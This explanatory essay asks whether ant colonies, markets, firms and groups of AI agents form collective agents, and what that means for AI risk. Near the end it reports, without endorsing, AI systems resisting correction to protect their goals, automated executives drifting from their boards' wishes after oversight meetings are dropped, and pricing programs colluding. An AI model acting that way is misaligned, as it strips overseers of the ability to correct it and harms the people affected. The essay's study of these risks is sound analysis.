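With an ant colony, it's harder to be sure that the ants have noticed a change. A colony could pick the better of two nests by following a fixed rule, so the test would have to change what a nest's features indicate about its quality, for example by making dark nests damp and bright ones dry, and let the colony experience both. If the colony came to prefer bright nests, its policy would have changed for a good reason. The nest-choice experiments with *Temnothorax* didn't reverse the value of darkness in this way, although the training experiment suggests that colonies can learn to give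 one feature more weight.

Ribeiro's one-way bridges are closer to the right kind of intervention, because they changed which route led home and most of the leaf-cutter nests adapted. Individual ants changed their policies, so the theorem about fixed policies doesn't rule out a collective agent there. But the experiment doesn't show there was one, since a model of many separate learners might predict the results just as well.

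### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for a boundary around the colony. A Markov blanket is a set of states $b$ that separates a system's internal states $i$ from the external states $e$, so that

$$p(i, e \mid b) = p(i \mid b)\,p(e \mid b)$$

Once we know the state of a system's Markov blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. The blanket has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a harvester ant colony, returning foragers could be the sensory states and departing foragers the active ones. If these were the only links, someone who knew what the foragers were doing could learn nothing more about the ants deep in the nest by studying the food supply. In real nests, heat and moisture also pass through the soil, so the foragers aren't the only link.

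Blankets are central to active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, a system forms expectations about the causes of what it senses and acts to avoid surprises. Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues (2021) applied the theory to foraging ants in *Active Inferants*. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) suggests treating each arm of a foraging colony as a hypothesis, such as "there is food here", with scent gradients as its blanket. The ants would then be testing several hypotheses at once.

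The theory also allows agents to be made of agents. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which several agents form a larger one. The members must affect one another only through their blankets, and the outward-facing parts of those blankets become the group's blanket.

Very many things have blankets, so defining agents by them may include too much. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) counts any set of states inside a blanket as an agent if it infers beliefs about what lies outside. The underlying principle, as *As One and Many* explains, is that any system with a stable boundary can be described as minimizing a measure related to surprise. If fitting that description is enough for inference, a stone might count as an agent. *Neural and phenotypic representation* also attributes a blanket to a city. Barandiaran and colleagues require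 an agent to create and maintain its own boundary, but this definition does not.

*The Markov blankets of life* offers a partial reply by distinguishing "mere" active inference from an adaptive kind, and argues that only the adaptive kind makes a system autonomous. Roughly, an adaptive system can take the future consequences of its actions into account. Testing whether a colony does this would mean changing those consequences and observing how it responds, which is again Kenton and colleagues' test. The blanket helps to identify the colony's boundary but is weak evidence that the colony is an agent.

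### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

Critics of these measurements often point out that some utility function fits any behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. The best reply is to choose the utility function before the test and keep it fixed, because one invented afterwards to fit each response predicts nothing. If we say that a firm wants profit, for example, we have to predict what it will do when the most profitable action changes. MacDermott and colleagues add that the goal should concern something other than the system's own actions, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of acting as it does.

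The result can also depend on which variables a model includes. If a model of a firm includes sales but leaves out profit, Kenton and colleagues' method will label sales as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues found that the method can give different answers about the same mouse, depending on whether the modeller lists the mechanisms as separate variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency always depends on choices like these, including where to draw a system's boundary and what to count as the source of an action.

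This doesn't make the verdicts arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we have chosen one, we can be wrong about how fast a train is going. Likewise, if we record only total holdings, it is a fact that the pepper markets aren't a single agent. People who disagree about whether a market is an agent may simply be using different variables, and they should say which ones. Some variables are also better choices than others. Kenton and colleagues recommend those that researchers know how to measure and change, which is easier to do with the price of bread than with a nation's will.

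A harder objection to answer is that we can predict a system by attributing attitudes to it even if it has none. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list. We could predict it by treating it as intelligent, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Testing the machine in new circumstances would expose it only if its list didn't cover every test. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to the intentional stance for a different reason, arguing that a theory of agency should explain how a system starts an action.

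Dennett replied that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Jørgensen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that rational, goal-directed behaviour may not be all there is to agency. How much this matters depends on why one is asking. To know how a country will respond to a carbon tax, one needs a model that predicts well, whether or not the country really wants anything. But deciding whether a company deserves blame for a disaster may require knowing more than any of these tests can measure.

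## Do groups of AI agents become collective agents?

AI agents are easier to experiment on than companies or ant colonies, because a researcher can copy the members, rewrite their instructions and run the same group hundreds of times. Most are built on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, but can also take actions such as writing files or placing orders.

Experiments on groups of AI agents have measured different things. A group shows coordination if its members adjust to one another, and competence if it does better than its best member could alone. It has a goal of its own if it changes its behavior to keep bringing about some result. Coordination doesn't guarantee competence or a group goal.

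### Which groups have a planner?

Many AI systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among helpers. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a programming system made up of a planner, an executor and a reviewer. None of the three has any objective except to get the code written, so the paper treats the whole system as the smallest unit that acts independently.

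Other groups have no planner. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini gave 16 copies of the company's model Claude the job of writing a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code for \$20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. Each agent chose its own tasks and claimed each one by putting a text file in a shared folder (InfoQ, 2026). If two agents tried to claim the same task, the second had to pick another. This resembles stigmergy, since a trace left by one agent changes what another does. But a person chose the goal for all 16 agents.

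Agents can also discuss a question as equals and revise their answers after reading one another's. But according to *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), one switch to a worse majority answer can be enough to turn a group's gain into a loss.

Open platforms and markets have no planner either. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, more than two million agents post and reply as they like. In financial markets, trading programs work for rival owners. Lee and colleagues regard today's trading algorithms as a society of the firms that run them, because the programs rigidly carry out human-designed strategies.

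### Guessing a number together

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether a group without a planner is more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

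Agents that all respond in the same way can get stuck. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 55, and each guesses 5, for a total of 50. If they all go up to 6, the total is 60, and if they all go back down, it's 50 again. They reach 55 only if five of them go up to 6 while the rest stay at 5.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information about a group's future that its members provide jointly but not separately. For example, suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and they win the next round if their picks differ. Knowing one pick tells you nothing about whether they will win, but knowing both tells you everything. One of Riedl's measures is

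$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits of information that $A$ provides about $B$. If $S$ is positive, the group's present error tells you more about its next error than the individual guesses do when you add up what each one tells you. The score can miss synergy when the agents duplicate one another, because the sum then counts the same information several times.

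Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation and a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Pooled together, the groups showed evidence of synergy with every prompt. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the usual 5% threshold, no more than you would expect by chance. The evidence therefore comes from a slight tendency across many groups rather than from a few highly unified ones.

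The instruction to consider others had a clearer effect. Agents settled into more distinct roles, and the guesses of any three typically helped predict the group's next error, which they hadn't done with the other prompts. However, adding the third agent's guesses to those of the most informative pair barely improved the prediction. Because the agents couldn't observe one another, Riedl suggests that they were aligning with the feedback they all received.

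These groups coordinated, and a short instruction changed how they did it. But the success rate didn't differ significantly between prompts, and Riedl didn't set out to show that a group could beat a single agent. A lone agent guessing the total could keep halving the range. In preliminary runs, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The experiment also can't show that a group had a goal of its own, because every agent had instructions to match the target.

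### Two million agents who mostly ignore each other

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured competence on Moltbook by planting agents that posed as ordinary users and posted problems, including 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects. The discussions reached the right answer 0.14% of the time. Working alone, GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%.

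These figures mostly measure silence, since 98.4% of the questions received no comments. Only 35 did, and the results for those are much closer:

| | Correct answers out of 35 |
|---|---|
| The discussion as a whole | 3 |
| At least one comment | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 7 |

There's no sign that discussion is better than a single model, but there were too few questions to conclude that it is worse. When Li and colleagues gave the discussions to nine models as extra reading, with explicit answers removed, three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

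Agents also left most of the easier tasks unanswered. In 103 school maths problems, different agents posted the facts needed for the solution in separate comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct. In another task, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 such threads, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others gave the correct next number.

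The agents could evidently combine information, at least when it was simple, but they rarely did. A manufacturer who ignores a price rise in the tin market loses money, whereas a Moltbook agent loses nothing by ignoring a maths problem. The study therefore shows that size alone doesn't make a group competent, but it provides little evidence of what the same agents could do if they had a reason to respond. It also provides no evidence that the platform as a whole had a goal.

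A fair test of competence also has to account for how much computing the group used. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a group's performance by the best that one agent could do with the same computing budget. If the result is above 1, the group has gained from working together. By this standard, the 16 agents that wrote a compiler were collectively competent only if one agent couldn't have done as well with the same \$20,000.

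### Conventions that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five meetings and didn't know that they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on a single letter by round 15. The agents coordinated without a collective goal, because each was only trying to match its current partner.

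Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had no detectable preference on their first turn, because a bias appeared once agents had some experience. In one version with only the letters M and Q, agents chose M 85% of the time after a particular pair of failed meetings, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same two meetings with the letters swapped. So the group's bias came from its members, but testing agents with no experience would have missed it.

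### Do language models follow the herd?

A group can also get stuck on an opinion that its members would not otherwise favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent learned what all the others thought and stated its own view, with no memory of earlier steps. If $m$ is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance that an agent chose the first was close to

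$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m + h)\big)\right]$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, $\beta$ is how strongly the agents follow the majority, and $h$ is their own leaning towards the first opinion.

Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. But if 96.5% of the group holds the second opinion, an agent chooses the first 3.5% of the time, which keeps the split where it is. The group can therefore hold the second opinion for a long time even though its members lean toward the first.

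In one run, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones, persuaded them to adopt the opposite opinion and then left. The ordinary agents kept the new opinion. De Marzo and colleagues call this misalignment, but they mean only that the group's opinion is the reverse of the one it would reach from an even split, which needn't be harmful. The persistence isn't evidence that the group has a goal, because such a group can keep whichever opinion it already holds. An ant colony that keeps using an old trail is path-dependent in much the same way.

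*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models with people. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each AI agent picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics, and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents chose independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song had already received.

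Seeing the running totals changed the models' choices more than it had changed people's. On the study's measure, the average gap from independent choices was about nine times as large for models as for people when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs people had liked when choosing independently, but the models showed no consistent correction. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the songs were ranked by popularity. The comparison is rough because people heard the music, while the models read lyrics.

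A trading experiment gave the opposite result. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four models a test that 32 finance professionals had taken. The models acted on their private information in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and around 20% of the professionals'.

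Prices may explain much of the difference, because they usually make copying unprofitable for traders, whereas recommending a popular song costs nothing. The models also relied on their own information when considering other people's trades would have been more profitable. When Hansen and Lee told them how to maximize profit, they joined cascades where that was the best choice. It isn't clear how AI traders behave in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews the research and finds no study that applies the usual measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

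Some apparent conformity may have nothing to do with other agents. The standard test comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose participants went along with a unanimous wrong answer about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts it by showing a model seven other participants who all give the same wrong answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the participants and repeated a wrong answer several times. Six small models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked them to check. The models abandoned 79.4% when the researchers attributed the wrong answer to a panel of experts.

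So an agent that changes its mind in a discussion may be responding more to repeated text than to the number of agents who agree. This is still influence, but it's a poor basis for competence, because one mistaken agent that repeats itself can have the same effect as many agents agreeing.

### How AI groups differ from ants and traders

Copies of a model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. If they also have the same instructions, they have no conflicting private interests, so they are more likely to share a goal than traders in a market. Identical weights alone don't guarantee a shared goal, because one copy may be instructed to get a low price for a buyer and another to get a high price for a seller.

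Shared weights limit a group's competence, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. The 101 doctors who pooled their evidence did so well only because their errors were independent. If 101 copies each make mistakes in the same 40% of cases, their majority is also wrong 40% of the time. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that AI traders in experimental markets ended up with more similar portfolio values than human traders do. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how much more intelligent than its members a group built from one model can become.

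Copies of an AI model can also look unified when they aren't interacting. If a thousand of them read the same news and sell the same share, an observer could predict them well by treating them as a single agent. One could test whether they form a group by cutting off communication between them and seeing whether their behavior changes.

Language, however, makes it easier for a group of AI agents to meet List and Pettit's conditions. Ants can't discuss a plan, and most traders see little of one another beyond prices, but AI agents can record decisions, notice when two plans conflict, and negotiate the kind of contract that Soares expected capable traders to sign. *From AGI to ASI* adds that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, so a large organization would need fewer layers of management. But agents can also spread errors through language, and their reasoning about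 one another can go wrong. In Riedl's game, agents built on the model Qwen3 sometimes got caught in endless loops of reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own strategies with the group's feedback.

A group of AI agents with common instructions is easier to direct than an insect colony. Editing one sentence of those instructions can give a thousand agents a new aim, so the group is highly retargetable in Flint's sense. As with the Forest Service and Congress, there is still the problem of whether that aim belongs to the group. A thousand agents with the same aim can still be a thousand separate agents, like the doctors in a cascade.

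### A market inside a single agent

Some researchers have tried building a single agent out of a market. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes systems in which simple programs bid for the right to decide what the agent does next. The highest bidder pays the program that acted before it, takes an action, and receives any reward that follows, along with the next winner's bid.

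Suppose a robot earns 10 for making coffee. A program that can make coffee will pay up to 10 to take control once the robot is in the kitchen. If it bids 9, the program that moved the robot there earns 9, although walking to the kitchen itself brought no reward. Programs that overpay to take the robot somewhere useless run out of money and lose control.

The programs pay their bids to one another, so their total wealth changes only when the robot earns a reward. Traders in the tin market want different things and spend their money on them, so there is no such total for anyone to maximize. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite a 2020 proof that, with a suitable auction, an equilibrium among the bidders produces the best possible behaviour for the whole agent.

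They also describe a version in which programs trade separate goods, as people do in an economy, and show that a market can reproduce the calculations of a simple neural network. The work is theoretical, with no experiments, and they acknowledge that searching through large numbers of simple programs would be inefficient. Still, if such a robot worked, it would be an agent by most definitions even though it has no planner. So the lack of a planner can't be enough to rule out agency in a firm or a colony.

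### Automated firms or a collection of services?

The hypothetical automated corporations in *From AGI to ASI* could be group agents in List and Pettit's sense, with their own beliefs and goals. The paper presents such groups as a plausible path to superintelligence but reports no experiment that has produced one.

The engineer Eric Drexler had earlier described a future without unified agents in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, many AI services each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Together they could do the work people expect of a superintelligent agent, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing its own goals across all of them. People could still build unified agents but wouldn't need to.

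The two views are compatible. *From AGI to ASI* cites Drexler when it suggests that group agents might emerge from markets for AI services. A market could begin as he describes and later contain firms that act as agents.

Imagine a wholesaler that buys its forecasting, purchasing, pricing and bookkeeping from separate AI services. It could make a healthy profit under either description, so competence wouldn't tell us which was right. Several experiments might:

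- Cancel a task. If the search for a cheaper supplier simply stops, that fits Drexler's model. If the firm finds another way to cut its costs without anyone asking, that suggests a goal beyond the task.
- Replace the services one at a time with a rival supplier's. If the firm's aims change with the new pricing service, they probably belonged to the old one. If they survive every replacement, they depend more on the firm's records and rules.
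- Make a change pay only if several services act together, such as raising prices and ordering less stock. Services that look after their own tasks may miss it, whereas a firm that adapts as a whole would do better on the causal test for collective agency.
- Give one service evidence against an earlier decision by the firm. A service that still treats the decision as settled is reasoning from the group's view, as Justice Kennedy did.

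The experiments on language models haven't gone this far. Riedl changed the agents' instructions but not what their guesses led to. De Marzo and colleagues changed who was in the group but didn't give the group a goal.

A firm with an orchestrator might pass all these tests only because the orchestrator is an agent and the others obey it. To rule this out, the researchers would have to replace the orchestrator with one that had no memory of the firm's plans and see whether the firm still pursued them.

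## Does it matter for AI risk whether an economy or a firm is an agent?

An automated wholesaler could ruin its suppliers whether or not it meets any definition of a collective agent. Several well-known arguments about AI risk concern this kind of harm, in which many firms, governments and machines each do something understandable and nearly everyone ends up worse off. Some of these arguments depend on institutions having goals of their own, while others work even if the only agents are individual people and machines.

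### Accidents, misuse and structure

People who study the dangers of AI often divide them into misuse, when someone uses a system to cause harm, and accidents, when a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risk, which comes from the way many actors and their incentives fit together. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. This may have pushed governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves into a general war, though historians still argue about how much it mattered. Nobody misused the railways, and they ran as their designers intended.

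Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would be about the same if one person or company had behaved better. If so, the cause is at least partly structural. They give the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

AI could make war more likely even if no AI weapons are used. If it helped countries track one another's nuclear submarines, a country that feared losing its submarines might strike first in a crisis. Competition can also make AI more dangerous. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking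 of cutting their unit.

The Uber crash was therefore an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the category has vague boundaries if "structural" means that such causes are especially important. The label can also mislead people about blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says the word suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Commercial pressure helps explain what Uber's engineers did, but it doesn't excuse them or their managers.

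### A web of automated companies

Critch describes a more extreme structural risk in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. To stop one person from going, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade that person alone.

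In his main story, competing companies adopt software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones trade more and more with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods are cheap, so regulators who look for harm to consumers find little to object to. By the time people realize that the web threatens their survival, they depend on it too much to shut it down. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

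Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate themselves instead of losing customers to digital currencies. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps replacing slower producers with faster ones. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explains that roles and market structure are a better guide to such outcomes than the choices of particular firms.

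Critch thinks that calling these processes agents would cause more confusion than it's worth. For readers who want to do so anyway, he informally defines such an agent as a process that cuts across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out and tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with one of them. The walk to the restaurant would probably qualify. Like Flint's definition of an optimizing system, this one requires little besides robustness.

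### Would aligned systems prevent it?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the production web could go so wrong if each AI system were aligned, meaning that it tried to do what its owner wanted. He argued that an aligned firm would automate and grow as fast as any other, but would then use the proceeds to meet its shareholders' needs, including drinking water. As the company stopped benefiting people, an aligned AI chief executive could at least explain the problem to the board and seek an agreement with other companies.

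Critch's original story is open to this objection. Its companies have "large and opaque networks of parameters" as their true objectives, so they are already misaligned with their shareholders. In the discussion that followed, Critch gave a version that starts without this misalignment. An automated chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it's still doing what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to manage without them, even though the executive warns that its decisions will fit the members' wishes less well. Boards at other companies do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they never reach a deal.

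Christiano replied that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the members really want. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and expects each board to accept a little less of it to keep up, so they disagree partly about what "alignment" means.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether noticing a problem is enough to prevent it. Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep the meetings, and their boards value the results as follows:

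| | Other firm keeps its meetings | Other firm drops its meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the meetings | 10 | 5 |
| Drop the meetings | 12 | 8 |

Each board does better by dropping the meetings, whatever the other does, but if both drop them, each gets 8 instead of 10. Two perfectly aligned chief executives would point this out, but their warning alone wouldn't change either board's incentives, just as announcing that a bank's loans are sound might not stop a run. A contract with a fine of 4 for dropping the meetings would change those incentives, because each board would then do better by keeping them, whatever the other did.

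Christiano expected capable aligned systems to arrange such contracts. Critch was less confident, and mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle. Carl Shulman, another participant, thought the boards wouldn't have to manage it alone, because a few powerful governments could impose a rule, and their own aligned advisers would tell them they were about to die. He pointed out that these governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons and have so far avoided nuclear war. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

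Christiano also thought that looking after people would be too cheap to put anyone at a serious disadvantage. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. If an owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share she reinvests, then after the economy has grown 10,000-fold, her share of it is

$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1} \approx 0.69$$

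times what it was. Christiano estimated that she would lose about half her share, so the simple model is even kinder to his argument than he was. But if she could reinvest only 50%, she would be left with about 1% of her original share. Critch's story is therefore much more plausible if keeping people in control is expensive, and he thinks that failures of coordination could make it so.

### When institutions no longer need people

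*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument to states and cultures. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them don't spread easily. If machines can fill all these roles, institutions can neglect people and still thrive.

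Suppose a government gets \$80 of every \$100 in tax from people's wages. An epidemic that keeps a tenth of workers at home costs it \$8. If only \$5 comes from wages and the rest from automated firms, the same epidemic costs it 50 cents. The government may still care about public health, but it has much less financial reason to.

Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. For instance, automated firms could pay for media that make it seem sensible to leave decisions to AI, and governments could then pass laws that favour automation. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes how a state's institutions could, without malice, treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and gradually remove it, while people keep their votes and formal authority.

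Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, and an aligned AI could invest that income for them. Kulveit replied that it's hard to diversify investments in a radically changing economy, and cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He added that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Someone who loses her savings today can usually go back to work, but that wouldn't help if nobody needed her labour.

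Davidson also asks how the people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power, since there are few of them and they could ask truthful AI systems what was about to happen. He expects a loss of human influence to end either in misaligned AI or in extreme power for a small group. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than those outcomes. Most people would still lose power if a small group kept it, and Davidson agrees that this could happen without anyone setting out to take their influence.

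Kulveit answered that formal power isn't the same as real power. British officials collect taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say over them. A commenter pointed out that British kings lost their power through open conflict, in which Parliament's supporters beheaded one king and drove out another. So the monarchy shows that an office can outlast its power, but it isn't good evidence that the people in charge will fail to notice or resist losing power.

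Resistance is also the main theme of *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026), which argues that accounts of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organized opposition. People may react strongly to what they expect AI to do. That makes a steady decline less likely, though conflict over AI could create other dangers. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes a more pessimistic criticism, that the argument depends on institutions being responsive enough today for people to correct them. If they aren't, remedies that rely on voters and courts may fail from the start.

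### Do the institutions have to be agents?

Most of the argument about gradual disempowerment requires only that governments and firms respond to incentives, not that they are agents. A government can spend less on schools when educated workers bring in less revenue, even if its decisions only reflect a balance among officials' private interests. Automated firms can use up farmland because it is profitable for each of them, much as Hayek's tin users save tin without knowing why it is scarce.

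But Kulveit also made a stronger claim in reply to critics, and this one does require something like group agency. He expects institutions to align their AI systems with the institutions' own interests, which fit human interests less well than they seem to, and he thinks leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. If Jensen and Meckling are right that a firm is only a meeting point for contracts, it has no interests for an AI to serve beyond those of the people involved. On List and Pettit's view, however, an AI could faithfully pursue a company's aims against the wishes of everyone in it.

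The US Forest Service's policy of fighting every fire outlasted the leaders who adopted it, which is some evidence for Kulveit's view. The evidence from American firms is mixed, because new managers changed some of the firms' habits but not others. Davidson's objection is strongest for firms whose leaders can easily change what the AI is for.

A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* suggested that corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it, would solve the whole problem. That may depend on who is allowed to make the corrections, because a system that accepts them only through official channels would also preserve any flaws in those channels.

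### Are corporations slow AIs?

Some writers think we already live with powerful artificial agents, in the form of corporations. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries so single-mindedly that it covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that such machines exist and "we just call them corporations", as quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*. The novelist Charlie Stross argued similarly that year, in a talk reported by Boing Boing (2017), that corporations are "slow AIs" that pursue growth above any moral consideration.

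Chiang and Stross both suggested that technology executives were projecting the ruthlessness of their own companies onto computers. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized Chiang's argument in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), pointing out how much of it rests on this diagnosis. Even if the diagnosis were correct, it would explain only why some people fear AI, and their fear could still be justified.

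Two features of corporations carry over fairly well to AI systems. A company's aims can differ from its members' aims, as when three employees' votes committed their firm to a sacrifice that all three opposed. Organizations can also resist correction, as the Forest Service did when it was slow to change its fire policy. But an AI system might resist for a different reason, because it foresaw that people would change its goals. New managers or better evidence may help change an organization like the Forest Service, but they wouldn't necessarily help with a system that was trying to avoid correction.

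The comparison is much weaker for thinking. Yudkowsky has argued that corporations far outperform individuals only on work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a huge company entering a Go tournament in 2010 could have done little better than send its best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. A machine that produced better ideas than any human would be a different kind of opponent from a large staff.

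Corporations are also slower and less unified than a group of AI agents could be. A board may take months to settle what such a group could settle in minutes. Departments slant the information they pass on to protect private interests, which copies of one model with the same instructions do not have. Companies also don't always maximize profit. Retail chains, for example, gave up millions through uniform pricing.

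A corporation is also limited by its dependence on people who can refuse an order, warn a journalist or resign. Automation removes that limit. Firms therefore become more like AI systems as they replace their workers, but experience with ordinary firms becomes a worse guide to controlling automated ones.

### Who is responsible?

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because they couldn't show that any one senior person was guilty. List and Pettit use this disaster to argue that the law should be able to hold a group responsible as well as its members. A 2007 British law allows courts to convict a company because of how its senior managers organized its activities.

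In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that AI systems raise the same difficulty, because an autonomous system may cause harm that neither its developer nor its user intended or could easily have foreseen. He tentatively holds that such a system, like a company, could in principle be a responsible agent if it could make moral judgments and act on them. In high-stakes settings, he would allow autonomous systems only if their developers had built them to make and act on such judgments, or if someone had agreed in advance to accept liability.

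Whether an automated wholesaler is an agent affects how a court could change its behaviour. If the wholesaler has stable aims and can revise its plans, the court could fine it and expect it to act differently. If it's only a loose collection of services, a fine may change nothing unless it reaches whoever chose, supplied or connected them. Those people should still be held responsible even if the wholesaler is an agent. After the Uber crash, it made sense to examine both the company and the engineers who had disabled the brake.

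Punishing the tin market makes no sense, because there is no one to receive the penalty. Individual traders can still be at fault, and so can a government that leaves bad rules in place.

### Correct a goal or change the rules?

If a firm has a harmful goal, its owners can change its targets, its managers or the instructions that its AI agents share. They may also have to change its records and routines, which can preserve an old aim. A market has no shared goal to edit, and persuading one trader to behave better often just leaves room for another to behave badly. A tax or a liability rule affects all traders at once. Critch thinks both kinds of intervention are useful. In his story, people could give each AI system a stronger aversion to pushing humans aside and also reduce the pressure to produce.

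*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The right change to the rules depends on which is happening. Two self-driving cars that both want to avoid a crash may need a way to tell each other which will go first. Stopping two pricing programs from keeping prices high together may require reducing communication between them. The programs can collude without forming a collective agent, because each may have learned that if it cuts its price, its rival will too.

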